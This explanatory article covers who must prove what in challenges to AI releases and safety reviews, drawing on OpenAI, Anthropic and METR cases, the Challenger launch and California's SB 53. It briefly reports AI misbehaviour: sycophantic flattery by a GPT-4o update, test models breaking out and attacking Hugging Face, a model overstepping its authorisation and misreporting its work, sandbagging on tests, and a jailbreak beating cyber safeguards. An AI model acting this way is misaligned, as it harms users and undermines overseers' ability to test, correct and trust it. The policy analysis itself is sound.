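# Burden of proof in challenges to AI deployment decisions and safety reviews

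## What a burden of proof is, and what can be disputed about an AI safety review

A burden of proof is the duty of one side in a dispute to establish a claim or lose. The idea comes from the courts. It matters to artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI models also test them for dangerous abilities, decide partly from those tests whether to release them, and sometimes test badly. A safety review consists of the tests, risk assessment and sign-off that come before a release. An evaluation is a single test, or set of tests, within the review. A challenger is anyone who contests the release or the review behind it, and their chances depend heavily on who must prove what.

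OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 illustrates the question. OpenAI had the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attack the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute found a way around them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration fault, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

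If a critic objects, either the critic must show that a working check would have exposed a weakness serious enough to stop the release, or OpenAI must show that it would not have. Nobody completed that check, so its result is unknown. OpenAI reports that outside testers ran separate campaigns against the safeguards, and that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity breach from those campaigns. The critic can reply that this evidence does not cover the institute's own method. If a judge found the two arguments equally persuasive, the side with the burden of proof would lose.

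### Burden, standard and presumption

Lawyers use "burden of proof" loosely for two different duties, and the law adds two further rules that affect how heavy those duties are.

- The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is balanced or missing. If the critic of GPT-5.5 bears it, and the judge cannot tell whether a working check would have stopped the release, the critic loses.
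- The burden of production is the duty to bring forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question at all. A critic with only a rumour of a bad test fails here, while one who can point to the configuration fault in the system card has at least something to put before the judge.
- The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. A judge who thinks it 60 per cent likely that a working check would have stopped the release finds for the critic if the standard is "more likely than not", the usual one in civil suits, and against the critic if it is "clear and convincing evidence".
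- A presumption is a rule that treats something as shown until the other side disproves it. If the law presumed that every model released without a completed outside check was unsafe, OpenAI would have to prove that GPT-5.5 was safe.

Presumptions vary in strength. In US federal civil cases, an ordinary presumption requires the opposing party only to produce some contrary evidence and does not shift the burden of persuasion.

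The burden of persuasion decides fewer cases than people tend to assume. If *p* is the probability the judge assigns to the claim that a working check would have stopped the release, then under the more-likely-than-not standard, a critic with the burden wins when *p* is above 0.5, and a developer with the burden wins when *p* is below 0.5. Who has the burden therefore changes the winner only when *p* is exactly 0.5. Under a higher standard, it matters for a wider range of *p*. Courts attach no official number to "clear and convincing", but if it meant 0.75, a critic with the burden would need *p* above 0.75, and a developer with the burden would need *p* below 0.25. Anywhere in between, the side with the burden would lose.

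*Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 US Supreme Court case, is a rare example of the burden of proof visibly deciding the result. Parents in Maryland disputed the school district's education plan for their disabled son. An administrative judge thought the evidence was close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge now called the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, as the side seeking relief, but noted that "very few cases will be in evidentiary equipoise".

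Missing evidence is a more common problem than evenly balanced evidence, and a flawed safety review can easily cause it. If nobody ran a relevant test, the judge may not have enough evidence to find a claim more likely than not to be true, and the side with the burden of proof then loses, even if the missing data might have supported its case. The developer also holds most of the evidence that does exist, including the version of the model tested, the logs and the internal discussion. A court may order the developer to disclose this material to someone who sues, but a campaign group that hasn't sued generally has to rely on what the company chooses or is required to publish.

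The burden of proof hardly matters when the record of a review is full. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and feed their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the review had included no test for sycophancy, and that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched anyway because its other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and it later called this "the wrong call". Anyone who had to show that this review was flawed would have needed little beyond the company's own account.

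### How a developer decides to release a model

Developers mostly make deployment decisions themselves, under their own published rules, called safety frameworks. These set out which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

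Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests in each area, with scores set in advance that would indicate a possible danger level. To estimate the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that seldom refuses requests and give it the best available tools. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel considers the test scores but is not bound by them. It decides whether the model has reached the level OpenAI calls High, at which it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, or Critical, at which it opens an unprecedented route. The panel may also ask for slower and more expensive work, such as attacks by human experts.

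For a model at High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguard against each, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The panel can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the panel's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For a model at Critical, the 2025 rules also require adequate safeguards during development, and development must stop until the company has specified them.

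People therefore make judgments at every stage after the automated tests, so neither a bad score nor a faulty test decides by itself whether a model is released. With GPT-5.5, the advisory group judged the cyber safeguards sufficient, though the institute had not verified the final version. To say what a completed check would have changed, a challenger has to work out what the group would have recommended after seeing the result, and what the leadership would then have done.

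OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. It also commits to record its reasons for accepting the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A challenger would want to see that document. The company adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, which amounts to a presumption against itself. That presumption covers what a model can do, but not whether the safeguards work, which was the open question with GPT-5.5.

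The process can end in a refusal, as it did in September 2026, when OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Neither failing falls under the three abilities in the 2025 framework, but after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch.

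### Who can contest the decision

An injured user can sue for damages, but a campaign group seldom has an injury of its own, so it relies on publicity and on pressing officials to act. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group complained that OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories but published no tiers for its major releases. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Only the state's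 attorney general can sue for that fine, so the Midas Project needs the attorney general to take up its case.

Attorneys general, the chief law officers of US states, can also go to court on other grounds. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that it had knowingly released unsafe products. In September he asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would bar the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. In the European Union, the regulator is the European Commission. According to Kodama and Chen, its enforcement powers over the largest models date from August 2026. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that declines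 to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies, so the developer bears a burden from the outset.

Employees can object internally, often before anyone else knows of a problem. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a story from *The New York Times*, describes how two OpenAI employees emailed executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Models under test later broke out and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. A spokesman said OpenAI took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them.

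Developers may also contest government decisions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of a US export control directive issued on 12 June 2026, which blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. If a company challenged such an order in court, the question would be what the government had to show to defend it.

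Orders of that kind are the exception. Someone who objects to a dam or a factory can usually challenge a public decision. An agency granted a permit under a statute that set out what it had to consider, and it compiled a record that a court can examine. Most AI releases have no such permit, statute or record, because a private company made the decision and the law did not require it to ask permission. US government testing before release is voluntary, and according to CSIS the executive order of June 2026 left it so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts two proposals for change: Anthropic's, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, and OpenAI's, under which the evaluator could not block one. Until something like Anthropic's plan becomes law, the rules that courts have developed for permits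 do not automatically apply to AI releases. For example, a rule about when an agency's mistake is serious enough to overturn its permit presupposes an agency and a permit. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a private release, but would need to find some other legal duty to base it on.

### Five things a side might have to show

Arguments about a release often slide between claims that need quite different evidence.

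1. That the system is safe, or that it is dangerous. This concerns the model and its safeguards, whatever the quality of the tests. The two claims are not interchangeable: where nobody knows enough, neither side can prove its own, and the result depends on which of them the law asks for.
2. That the review was flawed. This concerns the developer's conduct. The Midas Project's complaint is of this type, and it would stand or fall in the same way if GPT-6 Astra, one of the models concerned, turned out to be harmless.
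3. That the flaw changed the decision. Some legal rules contain an outcome test, under which a flaw counts only if the decision would, or might, have been different without it. Even the GPT-4o case is harder on this point than it looks. When OpenAI launched the update, it used its evaluations of misbehaviour such as deception more to track progress than to block launches, so a bad score for sycophancy might not have stopped it.
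4. That the release caused an injury. This needs an actual victim and a link from the harm back to the release. The attack on Hugging Face did harm of a sort that this claim does not reach, since the models involved were still under test.
5. That an employer punished someone for reporting the flaw. Here the dispute is about the employer's reasons, and the model may drop out of it almost entirely. Under SB 53 an employee who works on risk needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the Act. Such an employee can be wrong about the danger and still have protection. Being ignored, as the two OpenAI employees say they were, is a different grievance from being punished.

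## Who has to show that a system is safe before it is released

Sometimes nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous, and someone still has to decide whether to release it. The rules can let the developer release the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or require the developer to hold it back until someone, in practice the developer, shows that it is safe. US law mostly takes the first approach to AI companies, as it does to other software makers. It takes the second approach to drug companies and reactor designers, who have to satisfy a regulator before they sell or build. "Safe" in such rules means that the risk is below a chosen level, so a great deal also depends on who chooses that level.

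### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

Suppose a developer's experts would consider a model dangerous if it could succeed at 40 per cent of realistic cyberattack tasks. They write 40 tasks to test it, and it succeeds at 12, or 30 per cent. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 45 per cent.

If the company's rule blocks a release only when testing finds the ability, the release goes ahead because the score is below the line. If the rule requires the company to rule the ability out, the same result means it has to hold the model or add safeguards, because the plausible range runs past 40 per cent. Had the team written 400 tasks and seen the same 30 per cent, the range would have narrowed to about 26 to 35 per cent, and both rules would have allowed the release. A developer therefore has a reason to write the other 360 tasks if it has to rule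 the ability out, but little to gain from them if it only has to report what it finds.

Interpreting a model's failures is harder than dealing with small samples. A model that completes an attack in testing is capable of it, but one that fails may be capable too. The testers may have used poor prompts or tools, the model may have recognised the test and held back, or the tasks may have been unlike real attacks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend building a margin of safety into thresholds to allow for this uncertainty. For example, a company that wants to be confident the true success rate is below 40 per cent might act when the measured rate reaches 25 per cent. They also warn that a model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy for the risk it poses.

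In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards, without concluding that the model had the ability they were meant to guard against. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to show that a new model fell clearly short of that threshold or else treat the model as over it. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon with Opus 4's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the ability in every earlier model but could not rule it out in Opus 4, so it added the stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model.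 A policy that required them only if Anthropic had found the ability would have allowed a release without them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the drawbacks of such caution in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi. To miss very few dangerous requests, the biological filters have to block a significant number of harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

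Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version in early 2026. The new version relies on flexibility and on a "strong argument" that risks are acceptable, and Anthropic can change it at any time, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The 2025 safeguards continue. Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report on its models as a whole every three to six months. Its leadership, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can each veto large advances in capability. The policy also lists what Anthropic thinks every developer should have to do, but does not commit Anthropic to do it alone. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, complained that the company had dropped its promise to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

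The third version of the policy still requires Anthropic to make a case, but it no longer specifies what happens if the case is inadequate, so the company does not carry a full burden of persuasion.

### The 1986 shuttle launch

A default can also change during a single decision without anyone announcing it. On a call on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The overnight forecast was well below freezing, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to work. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past the rings. But gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C), and the engineers had no firm figures for how the seals would behave near freezing. NASA managers objected strongly to the advice. Thiokol's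 managers left the call to confer, overrode their engineers and recommended the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential inquiry into the accident, the Rogers Commission, that his side had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He said this reversed the normal practice, in which the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly. The lack of data on cold seals would normally have been a reason to wait, but that night it counted as a reason to launch.

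The discussion before the Challenger launch focused on flights whose seals had come back damaged, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. When the commission later added the flights without damage, it found a clear pattern: three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had damaged seals, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. Nobody made that comparison in the few hours before the launch, although the data was available. The engineers who opposed the launch needed it because they had to make their case right away, while those who wanted to launch did not have to make one.

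In her 1996 study of the decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers had simply broken the rules that evening. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept damaged seals over several years, and that anyone who wanted to overturn an accepted judgment was expected to bring numbers. On her account, years of successful flights had put the burden of proof on the engineers before the call began. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised the reasoning used to justify those flights. In a passage quoted in *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, he wrote that the damage showed the equipment was not working as designed, and that past survival was no guarantee for the next flight unless someone completely understood the cause.

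AI developers release models in a series, and each uneventful release makes the next one look more routine. But if nobody knows why the earlier models caused no disaster, their record is weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

### Should the developer bear the burden?

The usual argument for putting the burden on developers has four premises, and each has a serious objection.

One argument for making developers prove that a system is safe is that they hold most of the information about it. When Anthropic reported on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or developers, it removed some text from the public version to prevent misuse of the model and some to protect commercial secrets. A challenger would struggle to prove danger if the relevant text is missing. One objection is that this supports disclosure more directly than it supports placing the burden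 of proof on developers, since a law could give inspectors everything the developer has and still require them to show danger.

Some information about risk can't be disclosed because nobody has it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Where developers know no more than anyone else, the case for placing the burden of proof on them has to rest on the other premises.

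The developer also creates the risk, while the people exposed to it did not choose it and do not profit from it, so it seems unfair to make them justify stopping it. Critics say that putting the burden on careful companies may let careless ones release first. If one company holds back and a rival releases a similar model, the public faces much the same danger and the careful company has lost its influence. This objection is strong against a promise that one company makes alone but weaker against a law that binds all companies, though a national law does not bind foreign rivals.

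There is also the question of what a developer should compare its model with. A company can show that its model is no riskier than its rivals' without showing that any of them is safe. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to cover the total risk from its models, even where those models add little to what competitors already offer.

A developer can also release a system to a limited group first. According to Amodei, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not offer them generally until June. In between, it gave them to a limited set of partners to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He thinks Anthropic lost a large part of its several-month lead by waiting, but that the delay protected people because many companies secured their systems before attackers could easily get such models. A rule that barred even limited release until a system was shown to be safe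 would have blocked some of the work that made the later release safer.

Developers can afford safety tests, while campaign groups and injured users generally cannot. A rule that applies only to the largest developers, as California's SB 53 does, can avoid most of the risk that the expense would keep small companies out of the market. A stronger objection to relying on developers' tests is that whoever pays for an evaluation usually designs it, and the design can change the result. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that existing evaluations can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can shift results. The developer's ability to pay is therefore a reason to charge it for the testing, but does not settle whether it should also choose the testers.

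The last premise is that some harms cannot be undone. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit of releasing it now instead of waiting for more tests. Releasing it now is worthwhile only if *p* × *H* is smaller than *B*, which means that *p* must be below *B*/*H*. If the harm would be ten thousand times as large as the benefit, the developer should wait until *p* is below one in ten thousand. A 1 per cent chance of danger would then be far too high, even though it falls far short of proof that the model is dangerous. The calculation therefore determines how strong the evidence of safety must be, as well as what should happen without it. A much lower ratio of harm to benefit would justify a much more relaxed standard of proof.

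However, nobody knows *p* with any precision. Lawyers have an older idea for that situation, the precautionary principle, which comes largely from environmental law. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply it to the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They say that where a harm may be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. They argue that states already have a duty under international law to act on this risk, partly because the right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats, but they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if they are right, a duty on governments to regulate without waiting for proof of danger does not amount to a duty on companies to prove safety. A government could meet its duty by funding inspectors, say,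 or by requiring companies to report accidents.

The standard objection to precaution is that waiting can also do irreversible harm. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration point to safe and effective medicines that it approved too late to help patients who had already died. A model that speeds up medical research might present the same problem. AI releases also differ in how reversible they are. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own computers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can never recall the copies. Irreversibility is thus a strong argument for holding back open-weight models and those that might help someone start an epidemic, but a weak one for holding back most updates to a hosted chatbot.

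### Proof, evidence and affirmative safety

A more basic complaint is that nobody can meet the burden. When people working on AI policy argued about this in 2023, critics said they did not know what a proof that a model was safe would look like. They thought a rule requiring one would amount to a ban on new models. Some would have accepted a "burden of evidence" instead, under which a developer might, for example, report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model and that it had found no serious problem. Supporters of the burden answered that they had never meant to require certainty, and that companies should develop the tests that could convince a regulator.

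The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. A burden of evidence is close to a burden of production, and it does not determine who loses if the developer's results are inconclusive, which is when a default is needed. Supporters of a burden of proof want the developer to lose in that case. Critics who worry about a ban are worried about how high the standard would be.

*Affirmative safety* proposes that a regulator list the kinds of harm that matter and set an acceptable level of risk for each, and that developers be required to show that their activities keep the risk below that level. Its example limits are a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons or of a widespread loss of control, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a sudden economic shock. The proposal is modeled on nuclear regulation, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect core damage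 less than once in 10,000 years.

Developers could draw on three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from what the model does in tests. Cognitive evidence comes from its internal workings. In one proposed exercise, a developer would have to distinguish models trained to deceive from honest ones that gave identical answers, by examining only the models' internal workings. Developmental evidence comes from how the company built the model, such as a mathematical guarantee about the training method. Operational evidence, such as information security and emergency plans, would support all three.

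A regulator relying on testing alone would need to see a model pass about 300,000 independent trials without a dangerous failure to be 95 per cent confident that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 uses. (In general, *n* trials without failure show, at that confidence level, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.) The trials would also have to resemble real use, including use by determined attackers. Reactor designers avoid this problem by testing pumps and valves separately and combining their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts.

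Estimates of rare and unfamiliar catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions, as Raman and colleagues note, and may produce a very wide range when a regulator needs a clear cutoff. *Affirmative safety* acknowledged that, as of 2024, research on the internal workings of models had not produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's safety case. Its proposal answers the objection that developers would not know what they had to show, but it is doubtful that any of them could have shown it in 2024.

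### How a safety case works

Developers can argue that a system is safe, without proving it, by writing a safety case, a format that engineers already use for other dangerous systems. The developer starts with a specific claim, such as that a model carries less than a stated risk when particular people use it for a particular purpose. It divides this into smaller claims that together would make the main claim true, and gives evidence for each. It then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound. It removes the defeaters it can by gathering more evidence or changing the system, and records the remaining doubts so that whoever approves the system knows what they are accepting.

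Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows this pattern. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, is based on eight numbered claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that misbehaviour the company already knows about is expected to do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout its conduct that no one has noticed. Other claims cover what would limit the damage if these were wrong.

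Anthropic bases its claim about unnoticed misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of the training actually used, and direct tests of the models' behaviour. Each by itself supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic combines them into "very unlikely".

Adding up weak evidence in this way is legitimate if the pieces would fail for different reasons. If each of four independent checks had a 30 per cent chance of missing a misaligned model, all four would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if one cause could defeat several checks at once, the combined chance could be close to 30 per cent. Models' ability to recognise tests is such a cause, since it could distort both the direct tests and the company's impression of earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models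 may recognise tests more often than it believes. Feynman's point about the shuttle also applies to the evidence from earlier models.

A good safety case shows which claim each piece of evidence supports, so readers can find objections like these much more easily than they could with a test score in a press release.

### Reusing a developer's safety case

A developer can argue only about its model, but the harm often depends on how a customer uses it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried using a developer's safety case to support a customer's decision, as part of a wider effort to keep safety cases from becoming documents that nobody involved really understands.

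The customer was RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots to work beside people, for example in car factories. Four researchers played its safety experts and its decision-maker over twelve weeks. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write product code, provided that the risk of injury was very low and losses from faulty code would stay below $10 million. The team concentrated on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, perhaps by planting faults in the code. Google DeepMind had published a real safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 lacked the abilities needed for scheming.

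The team first considered letting the whole company use the model. Reviewers doubted that Google DeepMind's case was relevant enough to RobotCorp's situation, and they found significant defeaters that they could not remove. The team then changed the plan and restricted the model to use as a coding agent for the product developers. It also widened the system it was assessing to include the company's software checks, its way of learning from mistakes and the robots' working environment, and it added controls to detect and limit harm.

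These changes produced new doubts. Staff might notice a problem but respond too late. The model's abilities might grow during the period the case covered, which would especially weaken any argument that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Faulty code might already be running in customers' robots. The team also compared its case with official British guidance on disloyal employees, and realised that it had not considered whether the AI might influence a member of staff or help a malicious one. Above all, it had little evidence that the new controls would work. By the end, RobotCorp had postponed the decision on deployment and was deciding whether to invest in better controls and more evidence first.

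The exercise was a role play about a company with no real controls to test, so the lack of evidence for them proves little about real businesses. The failure of Google DeepMind's case to carry over is more informative because that case was real, though Barrett himself led the review behind the objections. The exercise is also relevant to the charge that putting the burden of proof on developers would amount to a ban. RobotCorp could not justify general use, but it could justify a small, reversible step that would produce the missing evidence. A rule that holds a system back until it is shown to be safe, but allows several such steps, would be less drastic than a single choice between release and prohibition.

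Barrett and colleagues also say that a customer building a safety case for its own product needs a safety case for the model inside it, and that developers do not currently make these available to customers. Where a developer may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, the developer does not have to write a safety case.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published three reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports between May and November 2026. In each review, METR accepted that the risk was low but found some reason for concern.

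The May review examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

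METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since suggested that the model could not do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. The lack of reports could count as evidence only because Anthropic had already released the model. Under a strict rule against releasing a system until it is shown to be safe, Anthropic would have had to make its case without that evidence.

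In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument about misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, though it did neither. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

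Whether the review favors Anthropic depends on both who bears the burden of proof and how high the standard is. Suppose a judge read the review and put the probability that the risk was low at 0.7. Under the more-likely-than-not standard, Anthropic would win whoever bore the burden. But few people would accept a three-in-ten chance of being wrong about a catastrophe, so suppose the standard were 0.95 instead. The release would then be blocked if Anthropic had to show that the risk was low, but allowed if a challenger had to show that it was not.

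The reviewers' reasons also matter. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the argument no longer holds once the company builds a stronger one, which may take only a few months. An argument based on good safeguards might still apply to the next model, but Jurkovic and colleagues found the safeguards less convincing.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has to rule out a crossing, this finding means it must act as though one had happened, as it did with Opus 4 in 2025, but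 if someone has to establish a crossing first, the finding requires nothing. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since the previous Risk Report, so it had decided what its own safety case needed to show.

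## Showing that the review was flawed

A challenger who cannot prove that a model is dangerous may still be able to prove that its developer reviewed it badly. A review is flawed when it falls short of a standard it should have met, which may come from a statute, the developer's own safety framework or the normal practice of competent testers. A court can penalise a flaw only if the standard binds the developer, so a test may be lawful even if every expert considers it poor.

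### Kinds of flaw

A developer may skip a test that it was supposed to run. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the Midas Project, reports that a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch. Outsiders can compare the tests a developer promised with the results it published, but a missing result may only mean that the developer kept it private, and the developer holds the logs that would show whether the test was run.

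A test may also be too weak to show what the model can do, for example because the testers made too few attempts or used an outdated version of the model. Developers often disclose some of these limitations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on a coding model released that February, reports that the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking test because of technical problems. It also reports that the experts OpenAI recruited to attack a key safeguard worked with earlier models, though OpenAI thought this was unlikely to change the results much. Neither fact proves that the tests were too weak. The best proof would be a higher score from a stronger test. To run one, a challenger needs the same model, preferably in a version that seldom refuses requests, which normally only the developer can provide.

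Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI uses the word "sandbagging" for results that differ so much from performance in real conditions that the test is invalid. Evidence of sandbagging may appear in the model's written reasoning, in its internal activity, or in a difference between its behaviour in tests and in use, and the developer holds most of this evidence. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. A review can be flawed in this way even if the developer was careful, which matters under any law that requires the developer to behave reasonably.

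Lack of time is easier to document, since contracts and emails show how long testers had, and outside testers keep their own copies. But a short test can be enough if it finds a flaw. In about ten hours of manual work, the UK AI Security Institute wrote a single message that defeated GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with many retries allowed. Failing to find a breach in that time would have been weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

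A developer may misread a test result. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Because the score was public, anyone could judge that argument. More often, a challenger needs the raw results and an expert to interpret them. OpenAI's outside testers submitted 21 general methods for getting past one of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, of which 6 worked completely and 14 partly. OpenAI decided that this was no reason to delay, given the model's other safeguards. To challenge that decision, a critic would have to show how the safeguards performed together.

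Lastly, a company may say something false about its review. The statement is public, but proof that it was false is usually in the company's test logs and internal messages.

### Laws that penalise the flaw itself

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalises some flaws whether or not they changed a decision or hurt anyone. The Act, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

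California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains three duties that matter most to a challenger:

- The safety framework that a large developer must publish and follow has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally.
- When it releases a new model, or earlier, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
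- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

To show that a developer broke its framework, the attorney general must prove what the framework required and that the developer did not do it, presumably to the usual more-likely-than-not standard. The Act sets no minimum quality for the framework or the tests, so a developer that honestly summarises a weak test has complied unless it promised a better one. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

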